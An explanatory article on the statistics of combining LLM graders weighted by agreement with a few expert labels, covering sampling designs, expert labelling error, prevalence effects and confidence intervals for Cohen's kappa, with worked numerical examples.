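# Weighting automated graders by agreement with a few expert labels: the statistical pitfalls

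## What it means to weight graders by agreement with experts

Developers who want to know how often an AI system gives bad answers can ask qualified people to read the answers. This works for a hundred answers but rarely for thousands. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes human grading as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Teams therefore use other AI models for most of the marking. A model prompted or further trained to mark outputs is a grader, which much of the literature calls an LLM (large language model) judge or an autorater.

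Automated graders make mistakes, so a careful team has experts mark a small number of the same outputs. If a panel of several graders marks every output, the team can give more weight to the graders that agree best with the experts. But expert marks are usually scarce. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, of which 13 used no human evaluators and the other 36 used a median of three.

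### Why teams use panels

Later papers on panels usually cite *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most evaluators relied on one large model, typically GPT-4. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, objected that this was expensive and that models tend to favour their own outputs. They built a panel of three smaller models from different makers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and took the majority vote on right-or-wrong questions. On one question-answering dataset, the panel reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.763 with human annotators, against 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

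The panel's advantage was limited. On another dataset, Haiku alone (0.873) scored slightly higher than the panel it belonged to (0.867). Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. Every grader had an equal vote, and the researchers left the choice of panel members to future work.

By 2026 evaluators were building panels from much stronger models. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so that one model's unusual strictness does not decide the score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used automated graders because testing ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each, took more than 10,000 evaluations. The researchers averaged three graders and calibrated the result on 300 scores from expert panels, which were consistently more lenient than the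 graders. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to check graders against human judgements on a representative sample and suggests that they consider using several graders.

### Five graders, 5,000 answers, 60 expert labels

Suppose a team has 5,000 answers from a chatbot, and five graders, A to E, mark each one pass or fail. Experts also mark 60 of the answers, drawn at random, and fail 12 and pass 48. An expert's mark is an expert label, and the 60 answers with both expert labels and grades form the calibration set. The grades compare with the expert labels as follows.

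| Grader | Also fails, of the 12 expert fails | Also passes, of the 48 expert passes | Agreement with experts | Share of the 60 it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 47 | 56 of 60 (93%) | 17% |
| B | 11 | 43 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 27% |
| C | 8 | 46 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 17% |
| D | 6 | 42 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20% |
| E | 7 | 44 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 18% |

The team usually scores each grader against the experts, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted vote on each of the 5,000 answers. In the simplest version, each grader's weight is its agreement figure, so A gets 0.93, B gets 0.90, and the five weights total 4.38. If A and B fail an answer and the other three pass it, the fail side has 1.83, less than half of the total, and the answer passes. No two of these graders can outvote the other three, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as a plain majority. For the weights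 to matter, the team needs a formula that turns small differences in agreement into larger differences in weight, which makes the results depend more on the 60 expert labels.

Papers on quite different problems use versions of this recipe. *SP^2DPO* (2026), on training models from preference data, writes it as a weighted mean in which each annotator's weight may come from "agreement with a small human-audit slice", but only as an optional variant. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), a competition entry on judging word meanings in stories, combined five models in four ways: equal weights of 0.2, weights based on performance on a development set, a linear regression, and a more flexible learned model.

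*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case close to the example. Two human raters applied seven yes-or-no safety criteria to 64 chatbot responses to messages written as if by people with psychosis, giving 448 judgements each. The raters' kappa with each other was 0.80, so the reference can itself be wrong. They settled their differences case by case. Against the settled labels, three automated graders had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74.

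The panel counts the weakest grader as much as the best and does no better than the best grader alone. This spread between graders is a reason to consider weighting them. However, the gap of 0.01 between the best grader and the panel is far too small to rank them. The 448 judgements cover 64 responses to only 16 different messages, so they hold much less information than 448 unrelated judgements would.

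### What the agreement figure hides

Graders B and C each agree with the experts on 54 of 60 answers, but they make different errors. B passes one of the 12 bad answers and fails five of the 48 good ones, while C passes four bad answers and fails two good ones. Sensitivity and specificity measure these two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of expert-failed answers that the grader also fails, which is 11 of 12 (92%) for B and 8 of 12 (67%) for C. Specificity is the share of expert-passed answers that the grader also passes, which is 43 of 48 (90%) for B and 46 of 48 (96%) for C. Some papers count a correct answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two names.

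Whether a panel helps also depends on how the graders' errors overlap. The standard simplifying assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one grader's vote doesn't help predict another's. The votes may still be correlated overall, because all the graders respond to the same good and bad answers.

Of 1,000 answers that the experts would fail, A misses a quarter and C a third. If their misses are conditionally independent, both miss about 83 of the same answers, or one in twelve. If C also misses every answer that A misses, both miss 250. Each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so individual scores can't be used to distinguish them. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on checking company accounts with several models, notes that models with shared training data violate the independence assumption. *Nine Judges, Two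 Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine graders carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### Marking answers and measuring a failure rate

The team might want its panel to mark each answer correctly, for instance to pull the bad ones before users see them. Or it might want the failure rate, the share of all 5,000 answers that the experts would fail. Marking every answer and counting the fails has long been known to estimate such shares poorly. For this reason, Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, describes estimating shares, which machine-learning researchers call quantification, as a task of its own.

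Grader D shows that a grader can estimate the failure rate accurately while marking many individual answers wrong. It has the worst agreement in the panel, with one answer in five marked wrong. Yet it fails 12 of the 60 answers, the same number as the experts, because its six false passes cancel its six false fails. Suppose the true failure rate on the full set is 20%, which means 1,000 bad answers, and each grader makes false passes and false fails at the same rates as on the 60. D then fails 500 bad answers and 500 good ones, so its estimated failure rate is exactly 20%. But anyone who acts on its individual marks misses the other 500 bad answers and throws out 500 good ones. Grader B makes 500 mistakes to D's 1,000, but its estimated failure rate is 27%.

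D's good count is luck, though. For any grader,

share marked fail = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

With D's sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 87.5%, its false positives and false negatives cancel out only when the true rate is 20%. If the developers fix the chatbot and the true rate drops to 5%, D's estimate is 14%, and if the true rate rises to 40%, D's estimate is 27.5%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a grader that recognises 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is right only when the true accuracy is 75%. The score is too high for systems below that accuracy and too low for systems above it.

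Combining graders by vote, weighted or unweighted, does not remove this problem and can make it worse. Suppose five lenient graders each have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are conditionally independent. At a true failure rate of 20%, each marks 84% of answers correctly and reports a failure rate of 12%. Their majority vote marks 86% correctly but reports a failure rate of 6.4%, which is further from the true rate. Three graders rarely fail the same good answer, so the vote produces almost no false fails, but it also misses more of the bad answers than any one grader does.

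*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of shrinking financial language models to make them cheaper to run, shows a similar gap between marks and totals. Two graders, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, agreed with a human labeller on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts, so weighting by agreement would give them almost identical weights. But DeepSeek's model tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Anthropic's tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Switching from DeepSeek's grader to Anthropic's raised the absolute scores by four to fifteen points. The study mainly tested whether the choice of data used to guide the compression matters. Every significant difference between those choices stayed significant and kept its direction after the switch, so a team that only wanted to know which data worked better could have used either grader.

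If two chatbots' true failure rates differ, the formula above implies that a grader shows that difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing graders by J. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses break a policy. The first grader is right on 85% of the responses and the second on 90%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. It would therefore show a true ten-point gap as about six points, while the second would show about five. From the published counts, the first marks 19.6% of responses as violations and the second 11.6%, so neither gives a usable estimate of the true 8.3% rate.

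Their argument depends on each grader having the same error rates on both systems, which can be false. In a biology case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the grader's J was near zero for one model and much higher for the other, and several correction methods favored the wrong model with high confidence.

The method should therefore depend on the goal. A team that wants accurate marks should improve the vote. For estimating the failure rate, agreement weights matter little, and the expert labels are more useful for correcting the graders' total, as in prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine grades with a few expert labels. The labels can also estimate the rate without the graders. If 12 of 60 labels are fails, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%, or about 600 to 1,600 bad answers among the 5,000. Using the graders is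 worthwhile only if it improves on that range.

### What the team needs from 60 labels

Sixty labels sound like enough for one measurement. In practice a team often wants most of the following from them:

- Examples for the graders' prompts, to show how the experts mark. Two fails and two passes used this way leave 10 fails for everything else.
- Each grader's reliability, which means five sensitivities and five specificities. All five sensitivities rest on the same 12 answers. A's 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 47% to 91%.
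- The weights. Computing them from agreement passes on the noise in the agreement figures, and fitting them with a regression adds at least five numbers to estimate.
- The choice of method: equal votes, weighted votes, the best single grader or a fitted model. The more candidates the team tries on the same few labels, the more likely the winner is just lucky.
- A final check of how well the chosen method works, on labels that played no part in the earlier steps.

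The last item competes directly with the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the data they use for tuning separate from the data they use for final results. It calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities, and the same logic applies to tuning a panel of graders.

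Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide a limited supply of labels into three blocks: one for ordering the candidate graders, one for fitting the rule that combines them, and one for choosing among the fitted rules. An even split of the running example puts 20 labels in each block, with four expert fails in each on average. A sensitivity measured on four fails can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

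## Choosing which answers the experts label

The team in the running example drew its 60 answers at random, so each of the 5,000 had the same chance of being labeled. Many teams instead label whatever answers are at hand, such as last week's, the ones users complained about, or short ones an expert can read quickly. This is a convenience sample, and it can distort every figure the team later computes from the labels.

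Suppose the experts label 60 answers that drew complaints, and fail half of them. The team now estimates a failure rate of 50% when the true rate is 20%. Agreement also changes, even if every grader keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, because it averages the two according to the mix of bad and good answers. On the random sample, A agreed with the experts on 93% of answers, and B and C on 90% each. When half the answers are bad, B agrees on 91%, A on 86% and C on 81%. A team that weights graders by agreement would now favour B only because it sampled answers that drew complaints.

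Labeling only easy answers overstates a grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of short answers and 75% of long ones, and half of the 5,000 answers are long. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but a sample of only short answers would give an estimate of about 95%, and the error couldn't be detected from those labels.

Some teams send the experts only the answers on which the graders disagree, since the rest look settled. Suppose that two of the graders, A and C, are both right on 4,500 answers and both wrong on 200, while only A is right on 180 and only C is right on 120. Their true accuracies are 94% and 92%. But when two graders disagree on a pass/fail mark, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on the 300 disagreements must add up to 100%. A scores 60% and C scores 40%. C's log-odds weight (the logarithm of its accuracy divided by its error rate) should be about 2.5,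 but on this sample it is −0.41, so a weighted vote would count a pass from C towards a fail and a fail towards a pass. The experts also never see the 200 answers that both graders marked incorrectly.

Disagreements are still the best answers to label when the goal is to decide whether A or C is more accurate, because answers on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. With 60 labels on disagreements, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the chance error) is less than one percentage point, compared with about three points for 60 labels on randomly chosen answers.

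### Repairing an uneven sample

A team can have experts label extra answers on which the graders disagree and still get unbiased estimates if it knows the probability with which it selected each answer. Inverse probability weighting divides each label by that probability, so an answer that had a one in 40 chance of selection counts as 40 answers.

Suppose the five graders split on 1,600 of the answers and are unanimous on 3,400. The team draws 40 of the split answers and 20 of the unanimous ones, so each sampled answer represents 40 split answers or 170 unanimous ones. The experts fail 18 of the 40 and two of the 20, a raw failure rate of 20 out of 60, or 33%. Weighting each failure by the number of answers it represents gives an estimated 18 × 40 + 2 × 170 = 1,060 bad answers out of 5,000, or 21%. The same weights correct the graders' scores. If grader D is right on 20 of the 40 split answers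 and 19 of the 20 unanimous ones, its raw accuracy is 65% and its weighted accuracy is 81%.

This weighting only works if every answer had some chance of selection. If the sample contains only disagreements, no weighting can make it represent the unanimous answers. The team also has to fix the probabilities before the draw, and the experts have to mark everything they receive. If they skip the confusing answers, the recorded probabilities are wrong. Large weights also make estimates unstable. One more fail among the 20 unanimous answers would raise the estimated failure rate by 3.4 points.

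### Random, stratified and active sampling

Drawing a separate random sample from each of several groups, as in the example above, is stratified sampling, and the groups are strata. How much it helps depends on how the team divides the labels. These are the standard errors of the estimated failure rate for the same 5,000 answers:

| Sampling design | Labels on split answers | Labels on unanimous answers | Standard error |
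|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 19, by chance | about 41, by chance | 5.3 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 19 | 41 | 4.8 points |
| Stratified, best division | 26 | 34 | 4.7 points |
| Stratified, mostly disagreements | 40 | 20 | 5.2 points |

The best division gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the expert marks within it. Experts' marks vary more on the split answers, but there are fewer than half as many of them, so they should get only slightly more labels than their share by size. Putting 40 of the 60 labels there loses nearly all of the gain. Calculating the best division requires the failure rate in each group, which the team doesn't know yet. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size is almost as good and requires only a count of the graders' votes.

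Stratifying can save more labels when the strata separate a grader's right marks from its wrong ones. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, tested this on search results, where the grader judges how relevant a document is to a query. Three language models graded documents from three public collections that already had human judgements. To simulate a labelling project, the researchers revealed these judgements one at a time and stopped when the 95% interval around the estimated agreement had narrowed to ±0.05. Grouping the documents by the model's grade cut the number of human judgements needed by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling. In all nine combinations of model and collection, the grade also predicted the model's mistakes better than the probability the model assigned to that grade.

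The 85% is the best case, and the stopping rule is risky with very few labels. If the first 20 labels in a group show no mistakes, the formula for the average error assigns that group zero uncertainty, although its true error rate could be as high as 14%. The kappa formula that Merlo and colleagues use works only when the strata are the grader's own marks. A team with five graders could therefore use it for only one of them, and would need another method, such as resampling, for the other four graders' margins of error.

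Active sampling gives each answer its own probability of being sent to an expert, with higher probabilities where the grader is more likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best probabilities for a fixed budget. Its estimate starts with the grader's mark on every answer. Where an expert has also marked the answer, it adds the expert's mark minus the grader's, divided by the probability of selection. The estimate is unbiased for any probabilities above zero, but its noise depends on them. The best probability for each answer is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that answer, capped at 1.

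For pass/fail marks, the expected squared error is the chance that the grader is wrong. Suppose that chance is 36% on 1,000 hard answers and 4% on 4,000 easy ones. Although the grader is nine times as likely to be wrong on a hard answer, each hard answer should be only three times as likely as an easy one to go to an expert. With 60 labels, about 26 would go to hard answers and 34 to easy ones. A team that sampled uniformly at random would need about 80 labels to correct the grader equally well.

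Nobody knows these chances beforehand, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call their rules "oracle" policies. They also list the cold start among the practical obstacles. One workaround is to sample in two stages: label a random batch to learn where the grader goes wrong, then use that to choose the rest. But a random batch of 20 would contain only about two of grader B's mistakes, too few to learn from. Disagreement within the panel is a substitute that needs no expert labels, but it doesn't reveal answers that all five graders get wrong. With 60 labels, a stratified sample in proportion to group size is probably the sensible choice. Active sampling makes more sense for a team that can get several hundred labels.

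By the same analysis, if a grader's squared error exceeds the variance of the expert marks, it isn't worth using in this estimate and the budget should go entirely to experts. At a 20% failure rate, that variance is 0.16. D is wrong on 20% of answers, so its squared error is 0.20 and it fails this test. E is wrong on 15%, so it only just passes at 0.15.

### When bad answers are rare

The precision of a grader's estimated sensitivity depends on how many bad answers the experts find, regardless of how many good ones they read. At a failure rate of 5%, 60 randomly chosen answers contain about three fails on average, with a one in five chance of containing at most one. If a grader catches two of three fails, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 21% to 94%. To find 12 fails, as in the running example, the experts would have to label about 240 answers.

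One remedy is to label more of the answers that a grader fails. If 5% of the 5,000 answers are bad, grader B would fail about 724 answers, of which 229 would be truly bad. If the team labels 40 of those 724 and 20 of the 4,276 that B passes, it can expect about 13 expert fails, compared with three in a random sample of 60. The team can then estimate much more accurately how often B's fails are justified. It also has more bad answers for comparing the other four graders, as long as it applies the sampling weights.

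It does little to improve the estimate of B's own sensitivity, however. The 21 bad answers that B misses are scattered among the 4,276 it passes, and nine times out of ten a sample of 20 contains none of them. The team would then estimate B's sensitivity at 100%, when the true figure is 92%. If the sample did contain one, it would represent 214 answers, and the estimate would drop to about 52%. Selecting answers that any of the five graders fails has the same limitation, since bad answers that the whole panel passes are still just as hard to find.

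### What expert error does to the scores

The calculations so far assume that the experts' marks are always correct. Suppose that experts mark 10% of answers wrongly, on a set where half the answers are bad, and that their mistakes are independent of the grader's. Because there are only two possible marks, a grader and an expert agree when both are right or both are wrong. A grader that is right on 90% of answers therefore has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and one that is right on 80% has a measured accuracy of 74%. The first grader's log-odds weight falls from 2.20 to 1.52, and the second's from 1.39 to 1.05.

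The better grader still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to eight, so the team needs more labels to detect it. Even a perfect grader would score only 90%.

Expert labeling errors lower measured sensitivity more when bad answers are rare. If a grader's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, both are measured as 82% on the balanced set. Its measured sensitivity falls to 65% when 20% of the answers are bad, and to 36% when 5% are. At 5%, the experts fail 14% of the answers, and about two thirds of those are good answers that they marked wrongly. When the grader correctly passes these answers, it is counted as missing bad ones.

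If the team knows the experts' error rate *e*, and the errors really are independent, it can undo the effect on accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

Correcting a measured 82% for an error rate of 10% recovers the true 90%. If the team assumes 5% instead, it gets 86%, and if it assumes 15%, it gets 96%, so a rough guess at *e* isn't much use.

Independence matters even more than the size of the error rate. In general,

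measured agreement = 1 − expert error rate − grader error rate + 2 × share of answers on which both are wrong.

The last term rewards a grader for sharing the experts' mistakes. Suppose the experts are wrong on 10% of answers. Grader P makes all of their mistakes and is wrong on another 10% of answers, so it is right on 80% and agrees with the experts on 90%. Grader Q is right on 90%, but its mistakes are independent of the experts', so it agrees with them on only 82%. The team would give P a weight of 2.20 and Q a weight of 1.52, but the correct weights are 1.39 and 2.20. More labels from the same experts would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

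Experts and graders could easily make the same errors. Fluent writing may lead both a hurried expert and a language model to pass an answer that contains a subtle error. A grader tuned on one expert's labels can pick up that expert's habits. Experts who see the grader's mark before giving their own may adjust theirs to match, which the team can prevent by hiding the grader's mark.

### More answers or a second expert

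A team with a budget of 60 expert readings can have 60 answers read once or 30 answers read twice. Reading more answers is better for estimating an average, such as the failure rate. If two experts' marks on the same answer have a correlation of *r*, reading 30 answers twice gives only as much precision as reading 60 / (1 + *r*) answers once. The two raters in the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues had a kappa of 0.80, which is close to a correlation of 0.80 when both raters fail about the same share of answers. At that correlation, reading 30 answers twice is equivalent to reading 33 once, and the standard error of a 20% failure rate is 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for 60 answers read once.

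But having only one expert mark each answer gives no information about expert error. Two experts who each err independently on 10% of answers agree with each other on 82%, so a team that observes 82% agreement can infer the 10% error rate on the same assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to have 45 answers marked, 15 of them by two experts who can't see each other's marks. Fifteen double-marked answers give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate, with a standard error of about ten percentage points if the true rate is 82%, but they would at least expose serious disagreement.

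When bad answers are rare, second readings are most useful on the answers the expert failed. At a 5% failure rate and 10% expert error, 60 labels contain about eight fails, of which about three are correct. Rereading those eight takes little time and would remove most of the false fails. It would not recover bad answers that the expert passed, but 60 labels contain only about 0.3 of these on average.

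### TASTE: 92 pairs of safety proposals

Expert labels are especially scarce when the outputs take a long time to read and the experts disagree about what is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Their scores implied which of two proposals each researcher preferred. At first, these preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

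The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised preference with the views of the two researchers who were not in that discussion, since people who have just discussed a question no longer give independent opinions. Agreement reached 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence, and rose further when the scores also had to differ by at least two points. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs built from 50 proposals, and other researchers would agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time.

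The benchmark excluded close calls, so its results apply only to pairs that at least one researcher found clear-cut. The results also depend on the mix of pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of all 92 pairs, but on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have matched them on about 46%. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions had told them not to focus on this.

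Sampling error alone gives the 60% score a range of about 50% to 70%. The true range is wider, because a single proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently at random, the top score would average about 60%. The model's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which is some evidence that the result isn't pure luck. The score rose by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time, although both tests used the same 92 pairs.

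Errors in the expert labels explain little of the gap between Fable 5's 60% accuracy and the other researchers' 77% agreement with the benchmark. If the benchmark's labels and the researchers' preferences are equally reliable and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. The correction formula then raises Fable 5's accuracy from 60% to about 64%. If the benchmark's labels are more reliable than the researchers' preferences, as the filtering was meant to ensure, the correction is smaller.

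But this calculation assumes that each pair has a right answer. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading can fix mistakes like these. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they put different weight on importance, tractability and novelty. Adding experts in those cases would show how expert opinion is split, but a grader that agrees with the minority isn't necessarily wrong.

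## Measuring agreement with kappa on a small sample

Once the experts have labelled the 60 answers, the team needs to score each grader. Raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. The experts failed only 12 answers, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them on 48 of 60, or 80%, the same as grader D. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance if both raters kept their overall fail rates but their marks were unrelated.

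Suppose the team is considering a sixth grader, F, whose marks compare with the experts' as follows.

| | F fails | F passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts fail | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Experts pass | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 14 | 46 | 60 |

F agrees with the experts on 52 answers, or 86.7%. The experts fail 20% of the answers and F fails 23.3%. If their marks were unrelated, both would fail 0.2 × 0.233 = 4.7% of answers and both would pass 0.8 × 0.767 = 61.3%, so chance agreement is 66%. Then

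kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.61.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A grader that passes everything has a kappa of exactly 0, which is the main argument for correcting for chance.

With only 12 expert fails, each verdict affects kappa a lot. If F had passed one more of the answers that the experts failed, its kappa would be 0.55. If it had failed one more of them, its kappa would be 0.67. Many papers use Landis and Koch's benchmarks to describe kappa in words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", so one verdict moves F from one label to the other. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

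A grader can also change its verdict when rerun on the same item. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 17 graders three to five times on the same comparisons, using the setting meant to make their output most repeatable. On average, a single run matched the grader's majority verdict on about 97% of items from one benchmark. At that rate, about two of F's 60 verdicts would differ from its majority verdicts on any given run.

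### Three ways to compute the margin of error

The simplest large-sample formula for kappa's standard error is

standard error = √(agreement × (1 − agreement) / number of answers) / (1 − chance agreement).

For F this gives 0.13, and a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.86. The same formula gives these intervals for the five original graders:

| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
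| A | 93% | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| B | 90% | 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| C | 90% | 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| D | 80% | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| E | 85% | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

All five intervals include a true kappa of 0.6, but that doesn't show that the graders are equally good, because they all marked the same answers and a hard answer can lower several scores at once. To compare two graders, the team should examine the difference between their kappas. *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients* describes how to do this. The team would draw 60 answers at random from its 60, with replacement, compute both graders' kappas on that sample, take the difference, and repeat the process about 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the data support a real difference.

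The simple formula treats chance agreement as a known constant, although the team estimates it from the same 60 answers. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a longer formula in 1969 that accounts for this. The NCSS software guide *Confidence Intervals for Kappa* says the simple version rests on faulty assumptions but often gives results close to those of the better one. For F, the results are close, with the longer formula giving a standard error of 0.125 and an interval of 0.36 to 0.85. A bootstrap of F's kappa alone gives a slightly lower interval, about 0.33 to 0.83, because kappa has more room to fall than to rise.

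The three methods can give very different intervals when failures are rare. Suppose the experts fail three of 60 answers and a grader fails three others. Kappa is −0.05. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.41 and an interval of −0.85 to 0.75, which is too wide to be useful but does show the uncertainty. The Fleiss–Cohen–Everitt formula gives a standard error of 0.02 and an interval of −0.09 to −0.01, wrongly suggesting that the grader has been shown to be slightly worse than chance. Missing all three bad answers is compatible with a true sensitivity as high as 56%. The bootstrap has the same problem. Because the sample contains no answer that both the experts and the grader failed, no resample contains one either, and the bootstrapped kappa never rises above zero.

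All three methods also fail when the grader matches the experts on every answer. Both formulas then give a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap resample has a kappa of 1. When agreement is nearly perfect, the formulas can give upper limits above 1, the highest possible kappa. A grader whose only mistake is missing one of the 12 bad answers has a kappa of 0.95, and the simple formula gives an upper limit of 1.05.

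Shan and Wang (2017), in *Exact one-sided confidence limits for Cohen's kappa as a measurement of agreement*, constructed exact intervals for small and medium samples because they considered the usual large-sample ones unreliable. A common alternative is to add 0.5 to every cell of the table before calculating anything. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) tested this by simulating two diagnostic tests on the same 25 to 100 patients, using a version of kappa that can count one kind of error as worse than the other. Adding 0.5 produced a dependable interval for the ratio of the two kappas. It also improved the intervals for their difference, but not enough to fix the cases where they had failed, which is discouraging for a team that wants to know whether one grader's kappa is higher than another's.

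A sample can be effectively smaller than it looks when its answers aren't independent. If the 60 answers come from 12 conversations, five from each, a grader that misreads one conversation may misgrade several answers from it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the standard adjustment, which divides the number of answers by 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation of the grader's performance within a group. With ρ = 0.1, the 60 answers are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for the grouping by resampling whole conversations, although 12 conversations are few to resample from.

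### The case for kappa on 60 labels

Some researchers have concluded that kappa shouldn't be used on samples this small. Eagan and colleagues simulated pairs of human coders and counted how often kappa was above a threshold in the sample but below it in the full data. Keeping this error rate under 5% took at least 400 items in one paper and 2,000 in another.

He, Baker and colleagues, in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, objected that this count treats all errors as equally bad. A sample kappa of 0.71 counts as a failure whether the true value is 0.69 or 0.30. They also considered the 5% limit too strict, since researchers planning an experiment usually accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. In their simulations, they fixed the true kappa, drew 100,000 samples of each size and recorded how often the sample kappa reached the threshold. With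 60 items and a threshold of 0.6, pairs of coders passed 32% of the time when their true kappa was 0.55, 17.5% when it was 0.5 and 3.5% when it was 0.4. So a grader far below the threshold will usually fail when tested on 60 labels. For a team that wants more certainty, He and colleagues suggest raising the threshold instead of discarding kappa. With 200 items and a required kappa of 0.75, coders with a true kappa of 0.65 pass 2.4% of the time.

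This is a fair answer to the claim that small-sample kappas are worthless, but it doesn't cover everything the team needs because the simulated data contained roughly equal numbers of the two marks. Assume the true kappa is 0.5, there are 60 answers, and the grader fails the same share as the experts. The Fleiss–Cohen–Everitt formula then gives a standard error of 0.11 when half the answers are bad, 0.14 when 20% are and 0.26 when 5% are. The chance of reaching 0.6 by luck rises from 17.5% when half are bad to roughly 24% when 20% are and 35% when 5% are.

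The simulations also show how often a weak grader passes, which is different from how often a passing grader is weak. Suppose a team screens 100 graders on 60 balanced answers each. Eighty have a true kappa of 0.5 and 20 have a true kappa of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.6, about 14 of the weak graders and 17 of the strong ones pass, so nearly half of those that pass are weak.

Weighting graders is harder than screening them because the weights depend on the differences between graders. Grader A's kappa is 0.11 higher than grader C's, and that gap comes from two answers. Figures from He and colleagues show that a chance error of 0.1 is common with 60 items.

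### Kappa falls when failures are rare

Consider a grader with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It is right on 90% of answers whatever the failure rate, but its kappa changes:

| True failure rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 88% | 0.14 |

The reason is easier to see when the formula is written in terms of Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If π is the failure rate,

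kappa = 2π(1 − π) × J / (1 − chance agreement).

J stays at 0.8 throughout the table. But as failures become rare, kappa's numerator shrinks faster than its denominator, because the grader still fails some good answers and so its fail rate drops less than the experts' does. When the experts fail 5% of answers, this grader fails 14%, and two thirds of those are good.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the team wants to know. When few answers are bad, most of the grader's fails are false alarms, and kappa reflects that. But the same grader, with the same error rates, could get a kappa of 0.43 on one dataset and 0.80 on another, so a fixed requirement such as "kappa above 0.6" is much stricter for a good chatbot than for a bad one.

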